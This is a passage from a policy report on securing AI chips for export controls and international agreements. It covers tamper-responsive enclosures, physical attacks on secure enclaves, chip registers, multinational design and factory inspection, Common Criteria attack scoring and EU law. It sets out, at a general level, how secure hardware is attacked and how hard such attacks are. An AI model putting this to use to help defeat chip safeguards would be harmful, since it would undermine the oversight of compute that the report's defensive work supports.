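Dedicated circuits could do this work more efficiently, but the amount of work depends on what the enclosure contains. An enclosure around the processor alone would have to protect the traffic between processor and memory, which is the heaviest. Enclosing the memory too reduces the work by more than two-thirds, and an enclosure around a whole rack needs to encrypt only the data leaving the rack for the network.

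Large enclosures are harder to repair. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, the run stopped 466 times in 54 days, and confirmed hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected stops. Not every repair requires replacing a chip, but technicians need access to cables, power supplies and coolers. At the supercomputing centre that replaced 0.45% of its GPUs a year, a sealed rack of 72 GPUs would have had about a 27% chance of going four years without needing a replacement. Operators could install spare chips and leave failed ones in place. Petrie and Aarne think this would work better in an NVL72 than in Google's grid-like clusters, where a failed chip disrupts the route between its neighbours.

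If technicians have to open the enclosure for a repair, someone must watch them and reseal it. Otherwise an owner could pass off tampering as maintenance. If repairs were frequent, the system would no longer be automatic and would need resident inspectors, much as the Cray in New Delhi did.

A tamper-responsive enclosure also has to avoid false alarms, which could destroy working processors. Petrie and Aarne suggest using several independent sensors so that an attacker cannot defeat the system by disabling one. But if any of ten equally reliable sensors can trigger the response, false alarms will be about ten times as frequent as with one. Designers could require two sensors to agree, but an attacker would then have fewer sensors to disable. Early versions might do better to erase keys and leave the chip repairable, at least until operators have seen how the sensors behave over several years.

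### How well the protection holds

Secure enclosures have protected small cryptographic processors for decades. In April 2025 four devices, made by IBM and Private Machines, held the highest rating under the American standard for such equipment. Petrie and Aarne knew of no public attack that had broken them, although researchers had broken an older IBM model. This record is encouraging but hard to apply to AI chips, which are larger and hotter. Manufacturers also keep many of their defences secret, so outsiders cannot easily judge them. Petrie and Aarne think that state attackers could probably defeat the best current enclosures, and that nobody outside government can say how much effort each device would take. This matters because an attack that takes a specialist team a month per chip would hardly help an owner with 50,000 chips.

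There is much more public evidence about confidential computing, the technology behind the software option. *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), a draft for the US standards institute NIST, describes how it encrypts data in memory even while a processor is working on it. A protected area of the processor, called a secure enclave or trusted execution environment, keeps other software from accessing the data and can sign statements about what is running.

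In late 2025 researchers showed that attackers with physical access could defeat enclaves from Intel, AMD and Nvidia. According to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, two of the attacks, TEE.fail and Wiretap, came from groups that included Daniel Genkin. Breaking the enclaves let untrusted users of the blockchain services Secret Network and Crust present signed statements that the services would accept as genuine. Genkin pointed out that a customer cannot tell whether a server is in a reputable facility or an attacker's basement.

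This is a serious problem for export controls, because a chip's owner always has physical access. A signed record from an ordinary enclave is reasonable evidence about a company that fears whistleblowers and inspections, but weak evidence about a hostile state. FlexHEG's enclosure is meant to prevent physical access of this kind, so the attacks do not show that flexHEG would fail. Rob Stubbs made a similar point in a reader comment on Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), writing that protecting a whole system would need the anti-tamper measures used in dedicated security modules.

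Confidential computing is also spreading to larger groups of chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates it as still needing research before governments could use it to check AI training, partly because it does not support work across several GPUs. That limitation comes from the 2025 flexHEG report and may be out of date. In March 2026 the cloud company Corvex announced that it was encrypting traffic between GPUs on Nvidia's B200 systems at close to normal speed, according to BriefGlance's *Corvex Achieves Confidential Computing Milestone on NVIDIA HGX B200 Systems* (2026). This is a vendor's claim about servers of eight chips. Encrypting this traffic makes the software option more practical for training, but it does not protect against an owner with physical access.

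### Prototypes and a rival design

Work since 2025 has mostly produced parts of flexHEG rather than a complete system. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that monitors a chip by measuring its power use in detail. According to a recruitment notice by the LessWrong user jonathan h, TamperSec is developing enclosures for AI hardware that the company says prevent even nanometre-scale changes to a chip. The notice includes no test results. Funders have also supported simpler mechanisms. *New funding round on hardware enabled mechanisms (HEMs)* invited proposals for a full prototype of delay-based location checks on Nvidia GPUs.

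One prototype destroys the chip with a small explosive charge. BSides Las Vegas' *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025) presents the method as effective and ready for use, but only four of its eight listed tests wrecked the chip. One knocked the chip loose, and the other three failed or had unclear results. The project, funded by the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Good Forever Foundation, left the connection to a tamper sensor for later. Even a reliable version would need permits and safe containment, and few data-centre operators would want thousands of explosive charges near their technicians when a false alarm could set them off.

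Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose monitoring every cable between the data centre and the outside world, instead of enclosing each chip and relying on a shared guarantee processor. A device on each cable would record a fingerprint of the data and remove places where the operator could hide a message. Optical splitters would let the operator see everything the verifier receives, so each side could check the device without trusting a processor supplied by the other. The verifier could later pick fingerprints at random and ask the operator to show, in a secure facility, that declared work produced the matching data. By the same sampling formula as before, if 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one.

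They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months, far less than the flexHEG programme. The device would also suit existing data centres, since nobody would have to open or redesign a GPU. It would make the results of a secret calculation hard to send out through the monitored cables, but it would not directly stop the operator from running one. Inspectors would therefore have to guard the whole building against hidden transmitters, unmonitored cables and anyone carrying a disk out.

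## A plan for producing secured chips that several countries trust

FlexHEG can reassure a foreign government only if that government trusts the design of the guarantee processor and the factories that build it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), the third part of the ARIA report, sets out how several countries could establish that trust, from agreeing on a design to tracking finished chips. An international body would run the process, probably starting with an interim standard that relies on existing technology. The plan is meant for rival powers as well as friendly ones, so allies could probably drop some of the most expensive measures. Much of the plan would also suit simpler mechanisms, because even a location check is unreliable if someone at the factory has copied the chip's key.

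### Agreeing on a design

The quickest option is to inspect a security module that a company already makes. As Petrie and colleagues describe it, the manufacturer would share its design documents and source code, foreign experts would question each design choice, and engineers would take sampled components apart to check that they match the documents. This would cost little beyond the experts' time and the destroyed components. But companies usually build such modules to stop only attackers with modest resources, and they rush to release the next chip. The security circuits may also be so closely tied to the rest of a GPU that another manufacturer could not copy them.

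Inspection can also miss a weakness that somebody planted. Aarne and Petrie mention suspicions that the US National Security Agency (NSA) weakened two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. Researchers later found that the NSA's unexplained changes to DES's internal tables had made it stronger against one kind of attack. A designer who keeps the reasons for a choice secret can therefore lose people's trust even when the choice is sound.

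Experts from several countries could instead design the parts together. Each choice would need a reason that the other countries accept, which would make a planted weakness much harder to hide. Aarne and Petrie think joint design matters most for the enclosure. Engineers can often prove mathematically that a processor's logic meets its specification, but they have no comparable proof for the enclosure's mesh of wires. The main drawback is that joint design would take longer. Participants would also have to share knowledge about physical defences that companies and governments usually keep to themselves.

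Countries that don't trust each other enough for that could each supply their own parts. In the simplest version, two groups of countries each build a guarantee processor to the same specification, and the device locks unless both processors give the same output. A hidden flaw in one processor is then of little use, because the outputs won't match. Countries outside both groups can also trust the device, as long as they believe the two groups aren't colluding. Aarne and Petrie suggest that duplication might raise the cost of the security features from, say, 5% to 10% of the chip's cost. For a $40,000 chip that is an extra $2,000, or $200 million for a cluster of 100,000 chips.

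A bigger problem than cost is that either group could stop every chip by making its own processor disagree with the other. Accidental faults could also lock individual chips. If each processor has a 0.5% chance of failing in a year, two processors that must always agree would lock about 1,000 of those 100,000 chips a year. With three processors and a majority vote, a chip would lock only if two of its processors failed, which would happen to seven or eight chips a year. But a majority vote requires a third maker that is independent of the other two.

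Somebody would still have to build the enclosure that all the processors share. Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting enclosures from different makers, though each extra layer would make heat harder to remove. Alternatively, each group could build the enclosures for the other's chips. Each would then want to make them strong, and the chips' owner could keep the builder's engineers away after delivery. Having each group build the other's guarantee processor would not work, because a deliberate flaw in it could let its maker restrict the other side's chips.

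The most practical choice for allies is probably to combine an existing open processor design with a new, jointly designed enclosure. In their technical volume, Petrie and Aarne add that the guarantee processor could be a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits the user configures after manufacture. A factory trying to plant a hidden circuit would then not know which part of the chip would handle the keys. FPGAs are generally slower and less efficient than chips made for one purpose, so they may suit early versions best.

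### Caliptra and OpenTitan

Several companies already share a design of this kind, called Caliptra, which is an open-source root of trust for data-centre chips. A root of trust is the small part of a chip that holds its keys and checks the first firmware to run, so every later security check depends on it. Microsoft, AMD, Google and Nvidia established the project in 2022, according to the Microsoft blog post *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025). CHIPS Alliance, the open-hardware group that hosts Caliptra, announced version 2.1 in October 2025 (CHIPS Alliance, 2025). Developers were preparing version 2.2 by August 2026, according to the group's conference programme (CHIPS Alliance, 2026).

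The complete subsystem has 1,640,145 logic gates, or under 7 million transistors at about four per gate, compared with the 50 billion that BIS once treated as a warning sign of an AI chip. Outsiders have a realistic chance of checking something that small. Independent firms test the logic with mathematical proofs, and the project publishes its code, tests and results.

Control of the project is much less international. Anyone may use the design or contribute to it, but the four founding companies decide major technical questions by a three-quarters vote, according to the CHIPS Alliance presentation *Caliptra* (2025). All four are American, so any three can settle a question without asking a foreign company or government. Among the foreign contributors, Samsung and Japan's Kioxia helped develop a feature that protects the keys of storage drives, and the Dutch chipmaker NXP was due to present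 part of version 2.2 with Microsoft. An allied version would have to give some of these foreign companies a vote.

It is unclear how many chips contain Caliptra. Bryankel claims "broad adoption" but names no products. Axiado does offer version 1.0 as an option in its chips for controlling servers. *How Open-Source Frameworks Are Quietly Displacing Proprietary Security IP Blocks*, from the analysis firm ABI Research, reports that cloud companies increasingly use the design. Around the time of the launch, SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra* expected Microsoft and Google to require it in all the computing, network and storage-controller chips they buy. Neither company seems to have confirmed such a rule, but large customers could spread a common design without a treaty by requiring it from their suppliers.

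Even if every GPU had Caliptra, it would perform only part of the guarantee processor's functions. It supports attestation but does not check what the chip calculates. Each company also builds Caliptra into its own closed design, so publishing Caliptra's code does not reveal the circuits around it.

Companies in several countries have already produced a related root of trust, OpenTitan. lowRISC, a non-profit in Cambridge, England, hosts the project, and Nuvoton, a chipmaker in Hsinchu, Taiwan, developed the first commercial chip with Google (Nuvoton, 2024). Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) announced in March that the chip had reached Chromebook laptops after seven years of work. Before that, the German institute Fraunhofer AISEC had tested trial and production chips by attacking them, which led to several improvements, according to its *Independent evaluation of the world's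 first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)*. Caliptra reuses some of OpenTitan's parts, and Google expected to install OpenTitan in its data centres later in 2026, according to lowRISC's *OpenTitan ships in Chromebooks*.

OpenTitan is good evidence that design, manufacture and testing can take place in different countries. But all the partners wanted the chip to succeed, and the German testers worked with its designers, so nobody had to find a flaw that a partner was trying to hide.

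### Watching the factory

Even if a chip's design is secure, the foundry could add circuits or leave out a protection. Aarne and Petrie therefore propose foreign observers at every production site, perhaps one from each group of countries, along with cameras and background checks on staff. The factory's machines could require an observer's permission to make anything other than the agreed processor. That might work on a separate production line, which Petrie and colleagues favour, but it would be hard on TSMC's ordinary lines, where the same machines make chips for many customers.

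Outside laboratories would then test every guarantee processor. Each production line would send its chips to randomly chosen laboratories, so a dishonest factory could not steer altered chips to a friendly laboratory. Inspectors would also take about one in 1,000 finished devices for more thorough tests, in which they would trigger the device's self-disabling mechanism and compare detailed images of its circuits with the agreed design.

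By the earlier sampling formula, inspectors would have a 63% chance of sampling at least one altered device if there were 1,000, a 95% chance if there were 3,000, and about a 10% chance if there were only 100. Because imaging is expensive, Aarne and Petrie would let inspectors image only part of the sample. If they imaged a tenth of it, they would have only about a 10% chance of imaging any of the 1,000 altered devices.

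The hardware for these tests would cost relatively little. For a million chips at $40,000 each, inspectors would use up about $40 million of chips, or 0.1% of the total. Aarne and Petrie would also give randomly chosen devices to outside researchers to attack, invite intelligence agencies to try to corrupt the production process, and reward any agencies that succeed.

### From the wafer to the data centre

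Chips that pass their tests go on a register with their owner and location, which inspectors can compare with the factory's output. Suppose a foundry reports 42,000 good dies, enough for at most 21,000 processors that need two each, as Nvidia's B200 does. The packaging firm reports 20,600 finished and 400 spoiled, and inspectors confirm that it destroyed the spoiled ones. The register lists 19,800 processors in data centres and 650 in transit or with resellers, and a trusted facility has destroyed another 90 that failed in use. That leaves 60 of the finished processors missing. These are far too few to train a leading model, but they could run a stolen one, so inspectors would ask the last registered owners to explain.

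Aarne and Petrie would register factories and machines as well as chips. The table's last column is an inference about who could supply the records.

| On the register | What inspectors check | Who could supply records |
|---|---|---|
| Secured chips | The owner still has the chip and nobody has opened it | Designers, server makers |
| Powerful unsecured chips | The owner still has the chip and has not added it to a large unregistered cluster | Designers, exporters |
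| Data centres | No unregistered AI clusters run there | Operators, electricity suppliers |
| Chip factories | No production line makes unregistered AI chips | Foundries |
| Chipmaking machines | The machine is in its registered factory and on its registered line | ASML, Tokyo Electron and other toolmakers |

Scher and Thiergart think tracking chips is more reliable than searching for secret data centres. Developers can increasingly train a model across several smaller sites, each of which is hard to spot, whereas only a few companies make advanced chips.

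A hidden factory would need machines that few companies sell. ASML knows where it installed its EUV systems, and its engineers return to service them. The older immersion machines are a weak point, because an agreement among allies would not let inspectors into the Chinese factories that own many of them. A strict ban on servicing would also remove the foreign engineers who can see what is there. The allies would then depend more on their intelligence agencies. Aarne and Petrie expect these agencies to look for unexplained new buildings on satellite images, investigate front companies and watch for sudden changes in AI researchers' behaviour.

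### Which chips the plan would cover

Aarne and Petrie leave the exact threshold to negotiators, but they cite the American export category 3A090 as evidence that governments can write a workable definition. They argue that the October 2023 version covered the relevant chips well enough that buyers turned from legal workarounds to smuggling. Nvidia's H20 weakens this argument because it was a legal workaround until April 2025.

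A threshold based only on performance would also cover gaming GPUs, because the best ones are not dramatically slower at AI work than data-centre chips. Aarne and Petrie would exempt gaming GPUs as long as nobody could gather them in large numbers. Major companies already avoid using them in data centres for legal and practical reasons, and anyone who bought a large share of the supply would attract attention. Governments could also discourage large clusters with a small tax on consumer chips that have fast network connections or that, unlike game-console chips, can run any program.

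The participants would also have to define a data centre and decide how many unsecured chips an owner may connect. Scher and Thiergart think that even sites with about 5,000 chips might need monitoring, since several sites could share one training run. The participants would need to revise any limit regularly because better software lets the same chips do more. Aarne and Petrie argue that owners of the largest clusters benefit from better software as well, so those clusters should stay ahead. Even if they do, a small cluster could eventually do something that a government once considered dangerous.

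### Chips already in use

Many unsecured chips would already exist when the plan began. Aarne and Petrie propose a census of these chips, starting from chip designers' sales records, and then a recall of some of them to add security features. The census could cover most chips fairly easily, because a few large companies own most of the world's AI computing power. It might miss chips that a government had hidden with the help of its own companies.

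New production would quickly reduce the unsecured share of AI computing power. If the total keeps doubling every seven months, as Epoch AI's figures suggest, the chips in use when secured production begins would make up about 9% of it two years later, even if nobody retired any. Those chips would still be as powerful as before, however, and at that rate each year of delay would more than triple the amount of unsecured computing power.

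Engineers could add a guarantee processor to existing servers through a spare slot, or use it to replace the module that manages the server. An owner could disconnect the processor, and a dishonest supplier could divert some of the AI chips before anyone installs it.

Owners could still use some unsecured chips for limited work. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of chips (128, for example) with fast links to each other and a very slow connection to everything else. The slow connection could carry a chatbot's answers but not the much larger amounts of data that chips exchange during training. This would need only minor changes to existing technology, though inspectors would have to visit to check that nobody had added a cable.

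### What the six parties could do

The table assigns these tasks to the United States, the EU and the four other main suppliers, based on an analysis of their industries, laws and past positions. Aarne and Petrie's paper does not assign the tasks to particular countries.

| Party | Step it could perform | What it could block | What it would probably want |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Supply the GPU design and Caliptra; collect designers' sales records | Access to Nvidia's designs and firmware; exports under US jurisdiction | Less diversion to China; protection of Nvidia's secrets |
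| EU | Arrange independent tests; set common rules for chips used in Europe | Use in the EU of chips that break its security or privacy rules | Location data under European law; no foreign off switch |
| Netherlands | Register lithography machines with ASML's help | New lithography machines and their servicing | Control over its own export licences; help against Chinese retaliation |
| Japan | Register Tokyo Electron's machines; supply a second guarantee processor | Machines that apply and develop photoresist | Faster US licences; the same checks for Japanese and American cloud companies |
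| South Korea | Count memory stacks; offer Samsung as a second foundry | Most high-bandwidth memory | Confidential output figures; protection for its factories in China |
| Taiwan | Make, count and package chips; register their keys; host inspectors | Most production of advanced AI chips | An equal vote; confidentiality for TSMC's customers; a share of the costs paid by others |

Most of these powers to block are too costly to use fully. If South Korea withheld memory, for example, SK Hynix would lose some of its best customers. A government could more easily keep selling the product and refuse the extra security step. Taiwan could let TSMC go on making GPUs but keep foreign observers out of the factory. The United States could threaten to use its export rules, but those rules give it no right to send inspectors into a Taiwanese plant.

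Taiwan would have the most work to do and the weakest diplomatic position. Most governments do not recognise it as a state, so a formal treaty body might exclude the place where inspectors would spend most of their time. An agreement between export-control offices or testing laboratories would be easier for Taiwan to join. The EU's difficulty is that its members adopt new export controls individually, so Germany would have to decide for itself whether to restrict Zeiss's optics.

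Dependence on one another could also keep the six in the agreement. Aarne and Petrie point out that no state has a full domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips. A government that left the agreement could not quickly produce unsecured versions of these chips on its own, so the others would have time to respond.

### Altered chips

A state that controls a production step might still alter chips without being detected, and its chances depend on how many altered chips it needs. A foundry could change the masks, the templates that carry the circuit pattern, but this would alter every chip made with them. Careful imaging of a single chip could reveal the change, although it might not show an alteration to the chemical make-up of a few transistors. Altering chips one at a time is slower but much harder to detect by inspecting a sample.

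If a government altered 100 of 100,000 chips, checking one chip in every 1,000 would probably miss them. Aarne and Petrie also propose distributing finished chips to customers at random. This is a strong defence if the government wants the altered chips for its own secret training run, because a company that buys 5,000 chips would receive only about five altered ones. But it would do little to stop the government from spying on that company, which would have a more than 99% chance of receiving at least one altered chip, and a single chip might be enough to steal a model.

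Duplicate processors would help more against spying, since any data leaving the chip would have to pass a processor that the attacker did not make. The allies could limit the expense by requiring duplicates only in data centres that hold the most valuable models.

### The designer's trade secrets

Only the guarantee processor's design would be public, so Nvidia could keep most of its GPU design secret. AMD and Nvidia develop Caliptra together while competing to sell the chips that contain it, which suggests that companies will accept making part of a chip's design public and keeping the rest secret.

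The connection between the open part and the closed chip is harder to handle. Inspectors could image a separate guarantee processor without looking at the GPU, but an attacker could more easily disconnect it. Putting the processor on the GPU's die would make it difficult to remove or leave out, but inspectors would then have to examine how it connects to Nvidia's circuits. Inspection could also expose TSMC's secrets, because the shapes on the silicon depend on the foundry's confidential library of standard circuits as well as the processor's published code.

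Imaging may reveal less to competitors than Nvidia fears, because anyone who buys a GPU can already take it apart, as TechInsights did with Huawei's processor. The design files are more sensitive, since they show what each circuit is for. Inspectors could bring their own images to a secure room at Nvidia or TSMC, compare them with the relevant part of the files, and take away only the result. The companies and the foreign governments would have to trust the people in that room.

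## Common Criteria and the certification of secure chips

Governments already rely on one another's tests of small secure chips, including those in bank cards and passports. The laboratories that test them follow an international standard called Common Criteria, which certifiers in Europe have used for almost 30 years, according to the European Commission's *Cybersecurity certification framework*. An agreement among allies on AI chips could borrow much of this system. But AI chips are larger and more expensive than bank card chips, and their holders are more likely to have a laboratory in which to attack them.

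### From written requirements to a certificate

A company that wants a certificate for a passport chip goes through four steps.

1. The company writes down what the chip must protect and against which threats. It usually starts from a protection profile, a published set of requirements for one type of product, and adapts it into a "security target" for its own chip.
2. A licensed laboratory studies the design, attacks the chip and records its findings in a technical report.
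3. A national certifier, such as Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), reviews the report. If the company and the laboratory cannot agree on how hard an attack was, the certifier decides.
4. The certifier issues the certificate. In the EU, the cybersecurity agency ENISA publishes the security target with it, so a foreign buyer can see what the laboratory tested.

Common Criteria has seven Evaluation Assurance Levels (EAL), which describe how thorough the whole evaluation was. A separate scale, AVA_VAN, runs from 1 to 5 and describes how hard the laboratory looked for weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. The EU regulation (EUR-Lex version, 2025) treats AVA_VAN levels 1 and 2 as "substantial" assurance and levels 3 to 5 as "high".

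The evaluation also covers factories. ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025) counts every organisation involved in developing and producing the chip as part of the developer, including a subcontractor that makes the masks. That definition would also include TSMC. According to TrustCB's *What happens to independent site certification with EUCC?*, the Dutch, French, German and Spanish authorities have had a working-level agreement on site audits for more than a decade, so a factory does not need a new audit for every certificate. Such audits could suit Taiwan, given its weak diplomatic position.

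### Scoring an attack

Evaluators estimate how much effort a successful attack would take by giving it points for the time, expertise, equipment, knowledge of the design, and access to samples it requires. More points mean a harder attack. Evaluators score each attack twice, once for working it out and once for repeating it on another chip, assuming the second attacker has the first one's written instructions.

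*Walking through the attack rating methodology to manage the trust* (Thiebeauld, 2015) gives an example in which an attacker extracts an encryption key from a secure element, a small tamper-resistant chip that stores keys. The attacker finds the key by statistically analyzing data such as variations in the chip's power use during encryption.

| Factor | Working out the attack | Repeating it |
|---|---|---|
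| Time | Under a month: 3 | Under a day: 3 |
| Expertise | Expert: 5 | Proficient: 2 |
| Knowledge of the design | Critical: 6 | Public: 0 |
| Samples | Fewer than 10: 0 | Fewer than 10: 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 3 | Specialised: 4 |
| Total | 17 | 9 |

The attack scores 26. A chip whose easiest attack scores 25 to 30 resists attackers of "moderate" potential, and a score of 31 or more means it resists those of "high" potential. The certificate in the example required 31, so the chip would fail. The example is eleven years old, but the current guide gives the same points. If better defences stretched both phases to more than a month, the points for time would rise from 6 to 13, bringing the total to 33, and the chip would pass.

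The largest entry in the table is for secret knowledge of the design, which puts open designs such as Caliptra at a disadvantage. If attackers could read everything they needed online, the total would lose those six points and fall to 20, two classes lower. The designer would have to make up the points elsewhere, even if openness had made the chip safer.

ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025) sets out a separate scale, on which "high" begins at 35 points, for payment terminals and other equipment in protective casings. Some of the attacks it covers are simple, such as loosening a tamper-evident sticker with hot air, much as the Super Micro defendants allegedly did with hair dryers. A heat gun counts as standard equipment and adds only three points across the two phases.

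This scale also adds up to nine points if the attacker needs long access to the device and risks discovery. That makes sense for a terminal in a busy shop. The owner of an AI server can work on it undisturbed, so the attack would earn no points for this factor. An enclosure that scored 40 in a shop, including all nine points, would score 31 in its owner's data centre and drop from "high" to "moderate".

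### Which governments accept the result

The worldwide agreement is the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA). Common Criteria India's *International Partners* explains that some members issue certificates, while others only accept them. A country can therefore join without running its own certification scheme. Cyprus did so in August 2025, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*.

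BSI's *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA* explains that members of the arrangement recognise evaluations only up to EAL 2, or those that strictly follow a collaborative protection profile, a set of requirements developed jointly for one type of product. Other members would generally recognise a passport chip's certificate only up to EAL 2, even if the chip had been tested to a much higher level.

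European governments went further among themselves by recognising certificates at AVA_VAN levels 4 and 5 for smart cards and for hardware with security boxes. They did this under the SOG-IS agreement, whose latest version dates from January 2010. CCLab's *Implementing EUCC* (2026) puts the number of EU countries using the SOG-IS framework at 17. The EU then turned the agreement into the EUCC, a scheme for all its members, through *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482*. National authorities have been able to issue EUCC certificates since 27 February 2025, and certifiers review one another's work.

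| | Worldwide arrangement | European recognition at high levels |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Issues certificates | Outside |
| Japan | Issues certificates | Outside |
| South Korea | Issues certificates | Outside |
| Netherlands | Issues certificates | Inside |
| Taiwan | Not a member | Outside |

Japan is closer to the European system than the table suggests. Its certifier, IPA, publishes the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2023). ENISA based its own guide on this document, so Japanese and European evaluators can already use the same scoring. Taiwanese companies can apply to certifiers abroad, but Taiwan has no vote on the rules.

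The CCRA does not require the United States to accept a Dutch certificate at AVA_VAN 5 as proof of more than EAL 2. The EUCC regulation allows recognition agreements with countries outside the EU, though the EU does not seem to have concluded any yet. An agreement with the United States, Japan and South Korea that covered only chip security modules would be a much smaller undertaking than creating a new treaty body.

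Such an agreement would also require trust in the certifiers. Common Criteria's *Members of the CCRA* lists the American certifier, the National Information Assurance Partnership, at a Defense Department address at Fort Meade, where the NSA is also headquartered. A European buyer worried about American back doors would probably want another certifier to check the chip as well.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

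Common Criteria certification is mostly voluntary, but the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will impose security duties on manufacturers of most hardware and software sold in the EU. The law entered into force on 10 December 2024, and most of its requirements apply from 11 December 2027, according to IBF Solutions, a compliance consultancy.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2392* sorts tamper-resistant chips by the AVA_VAN level their makers designed them to meet. Processors at level 2 or 3 are "important" products. Secure elements at level 4 or above are "critical", whether they are separate chips or part of a larger one. Devices with a tamper-evident or tamper-responsive casing that protects sensitive data are critical too. Manufacturers of all three will need an outside assessment, and the EU could later require a European certificate for the critical ones.

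A product's category depends on the core function of the product as a whole. A smartphone that contains a password manager is not classified as a password manager, and a GPU with a secure element on its die would probably not be classified as a secure element. HSF Kramer's *Cyber Resilience Act Commission clarifies important and critical product categories* points out that components are classified in their own right when companies sell them separately, which would apply to a guarantee processor sold that way. An AI server in a flexHEG enclosure is harder to classify because it would fit much of the description of a security box, but its main function would be to train and run models.

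If the Chip Security Act becomes law this month in its June version, the Commerce Department's final rule on location checks will be due at the end of 2027, within weeks of the European date. Designers would then have to make the same chips meet both sets of requirements.

The text of the two laws does not conflict. The European categories mention location tracking only for toys, so reporting its location would not move a GPU into a stricter class. But every product also has to meet the general requirements in the Act's Annex I, which require manufacturers to handle only the data a product needs for its intended purpose, personal or not, and to limit the ways an attacker could get in. A timed, signed reply contains very little data, but a regulator could still ask why a processor has to report its location in order to calculate. The designer would then have to argue that export compliance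 is part of the product's purpose. A remote shutdown feature would be much harder to defend, because Annex I also protects the availability of a product's basic functions.

EU data protection law applies only to information about identifiable people. A chip's location in a company's data centre usually doesn't count, but a record linking the chip to a named administrator might. An American order alone would not justify sending such records to Washington. Article 48 of the General Data Protection Regulation generally recognises foreign authorities' orders only if they rest on an international agreement, though it leaves other legal grounds for a transfer open. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence collects much more than a location and would need closer legal review than a simple delay check. A European body could reduce the risk by running the landmark servers and sending BIS only a pass or a fail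 for each chip.

An EU certificate would also leave out much of what worries European governments about American chips. The revision of the Cybersecurity Act that the Commission proposed on 20 January 2026 would limit certification schemes to technical risks, according to Cullen International's *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2 Changes to the EU cybersecurity certification framework* (2026). A laboratory could confirm that a chip protects its keys well, but the certificate would not cover whether the US government can order the designer to change the firmware. Member states have already argued over whether certificates for cloud services should cover more than technical risks.

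### Size, heat and yearly products

A whole GPU is far too large for this kind of evaluation. Thiebeauld argues that laboratories can examine a secure chip fully and in depth because it is small and closed, but that they cannot fully cover a mobile device. He also warns that a certificate does not mean the whole product is secure, because the evaluation covers only a defined set of things to protect. For an AI chip, that set would be the key store, the signing circuit and perhaps the tamper sensors. A hidden circuit elsewhere on the die could escape notice, so a certificate would not have settled the Chinese government's questions about the H20.

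Certifiers already have a template for evaluating only the secure part of a chip. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) recommends, among other protection profiles, one for a secure subsystem inside a larger chip. Nvidia could in principle use that profile to have its root of trust certified without having a laboratory evaluate the rest of the GPU.

Heat is mainly a problem for the manufacturer. Makers of security boxes often fill them with epoxy resin, which an attacker has to dissolve or scrape away. Resin would trap an AI chip's heat. Laboratories could use the same method to test a thinner or ventilated enclosure, but such an enclosure might well score lower.

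Reusing earlier evaluations could make time less of an obstacle to certifying AI chips. ENISA expects the attack tests on a new smart-card chip at the top level to take about three person-months, not counting the analysis beforehand. AI chip designers now release new products about once a year, too often to start from nothing each time. The 2025 regulation lets certifiers approve a series of related products together and handle minor changes without a new evaluation. However, moving the same security module to a new manufacturing process changes its physical layout, and with it what an attacker can measure or cut, so laboratories would probably have to repeat at least the physical tests.

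### When the owner is the attacker

Smart-card evaluators already assume that the attacker has bought the card and can take it apart at leisure. This makes their method a better starting point for export controls than most computer security testing, which focuses more on network intruders. O'Donoghue (2026), in *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform*, criticises the method for concentrating on physical attacks, since connected devices mostly face remote ones, but this focus is an advantage when a chip's owner may be a smuggler.

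Another of his criticisms applies more strongly. Many smart cards share a key, but larger chips usually have individual ones, so an attacker has to repeat the attack on each chip, and the danger is an attack that is easy to repeat. If each chip took a day, as in Thiebeauld's example, a smuggler with 5,000 chips and ten sets of equipment would need 500 days. At an hour per chip, the job would take about three weeks of continuous work, yet the score would fall by only three points. An allied standard should therefore set a separate minimum for the effort of repeating an attack, instead of relying on the total score.

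The scale also gives little information about whether a chip can resist a government. An attack would score 44 points, even without inside knowledge, if it took more than four months in each phase and required experts in several fields and several kinds of custom-built or very expensive equipment. Since 31 points are enough for "high", the best rating, a chip can earn that rating and still be broken by a team that a large state could easily assemble.

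The number of samples an attacker needs raises a similar problem. For a mass-produced chip, ENISA treats an attack as impractical if working it out takes 2,000 samples or more, and the chip then rates as "high" against that attack. At $40,000 each, 2,000 AI chips would cost $80 million. That is far too much to spend on emptying bank accounts, but a government might pay it for a method that worked on every chip it had smuggled. The allies could add a class above "high" for this kind of opponent, although the laboratories would probably need help from intelligence agencies to test chips against it.

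Thiebeauld describes a certificate as valid only on the day of issue, because attacks keep improving. Under the 2025 regulation, certifiers can reassess an unchanged product when the threats change and withdraw its certificate if it fails. Banks can cope with withdrawals because they normally replace a generation of cards every three to five years. Replacing 100,000 AI chips would cost $4 billion, and few owners would do that just because a laboratory had found a new attack. Governments would need to agree in advance on how to handle chips that lose their certificates, for example by inspecting them more often until their owners retire them.

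## Pax Silica and the bilateral technology deals

The governments that would have to agree on such rules already meet in Pax Silica, a coalition on AI supply chains that the US State Department launched in December 2025. The United States, Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the EU have signed its founding declaration, and Taiwan takes part without signing. The declaration does not commit its signatories to building security features into chips. An EU–US statement of August 2025 comes closer to such a commitment. In it, the EU planned to align its technology security requirements with American ones while buying American AI chips.

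### From seven signatories to about 24

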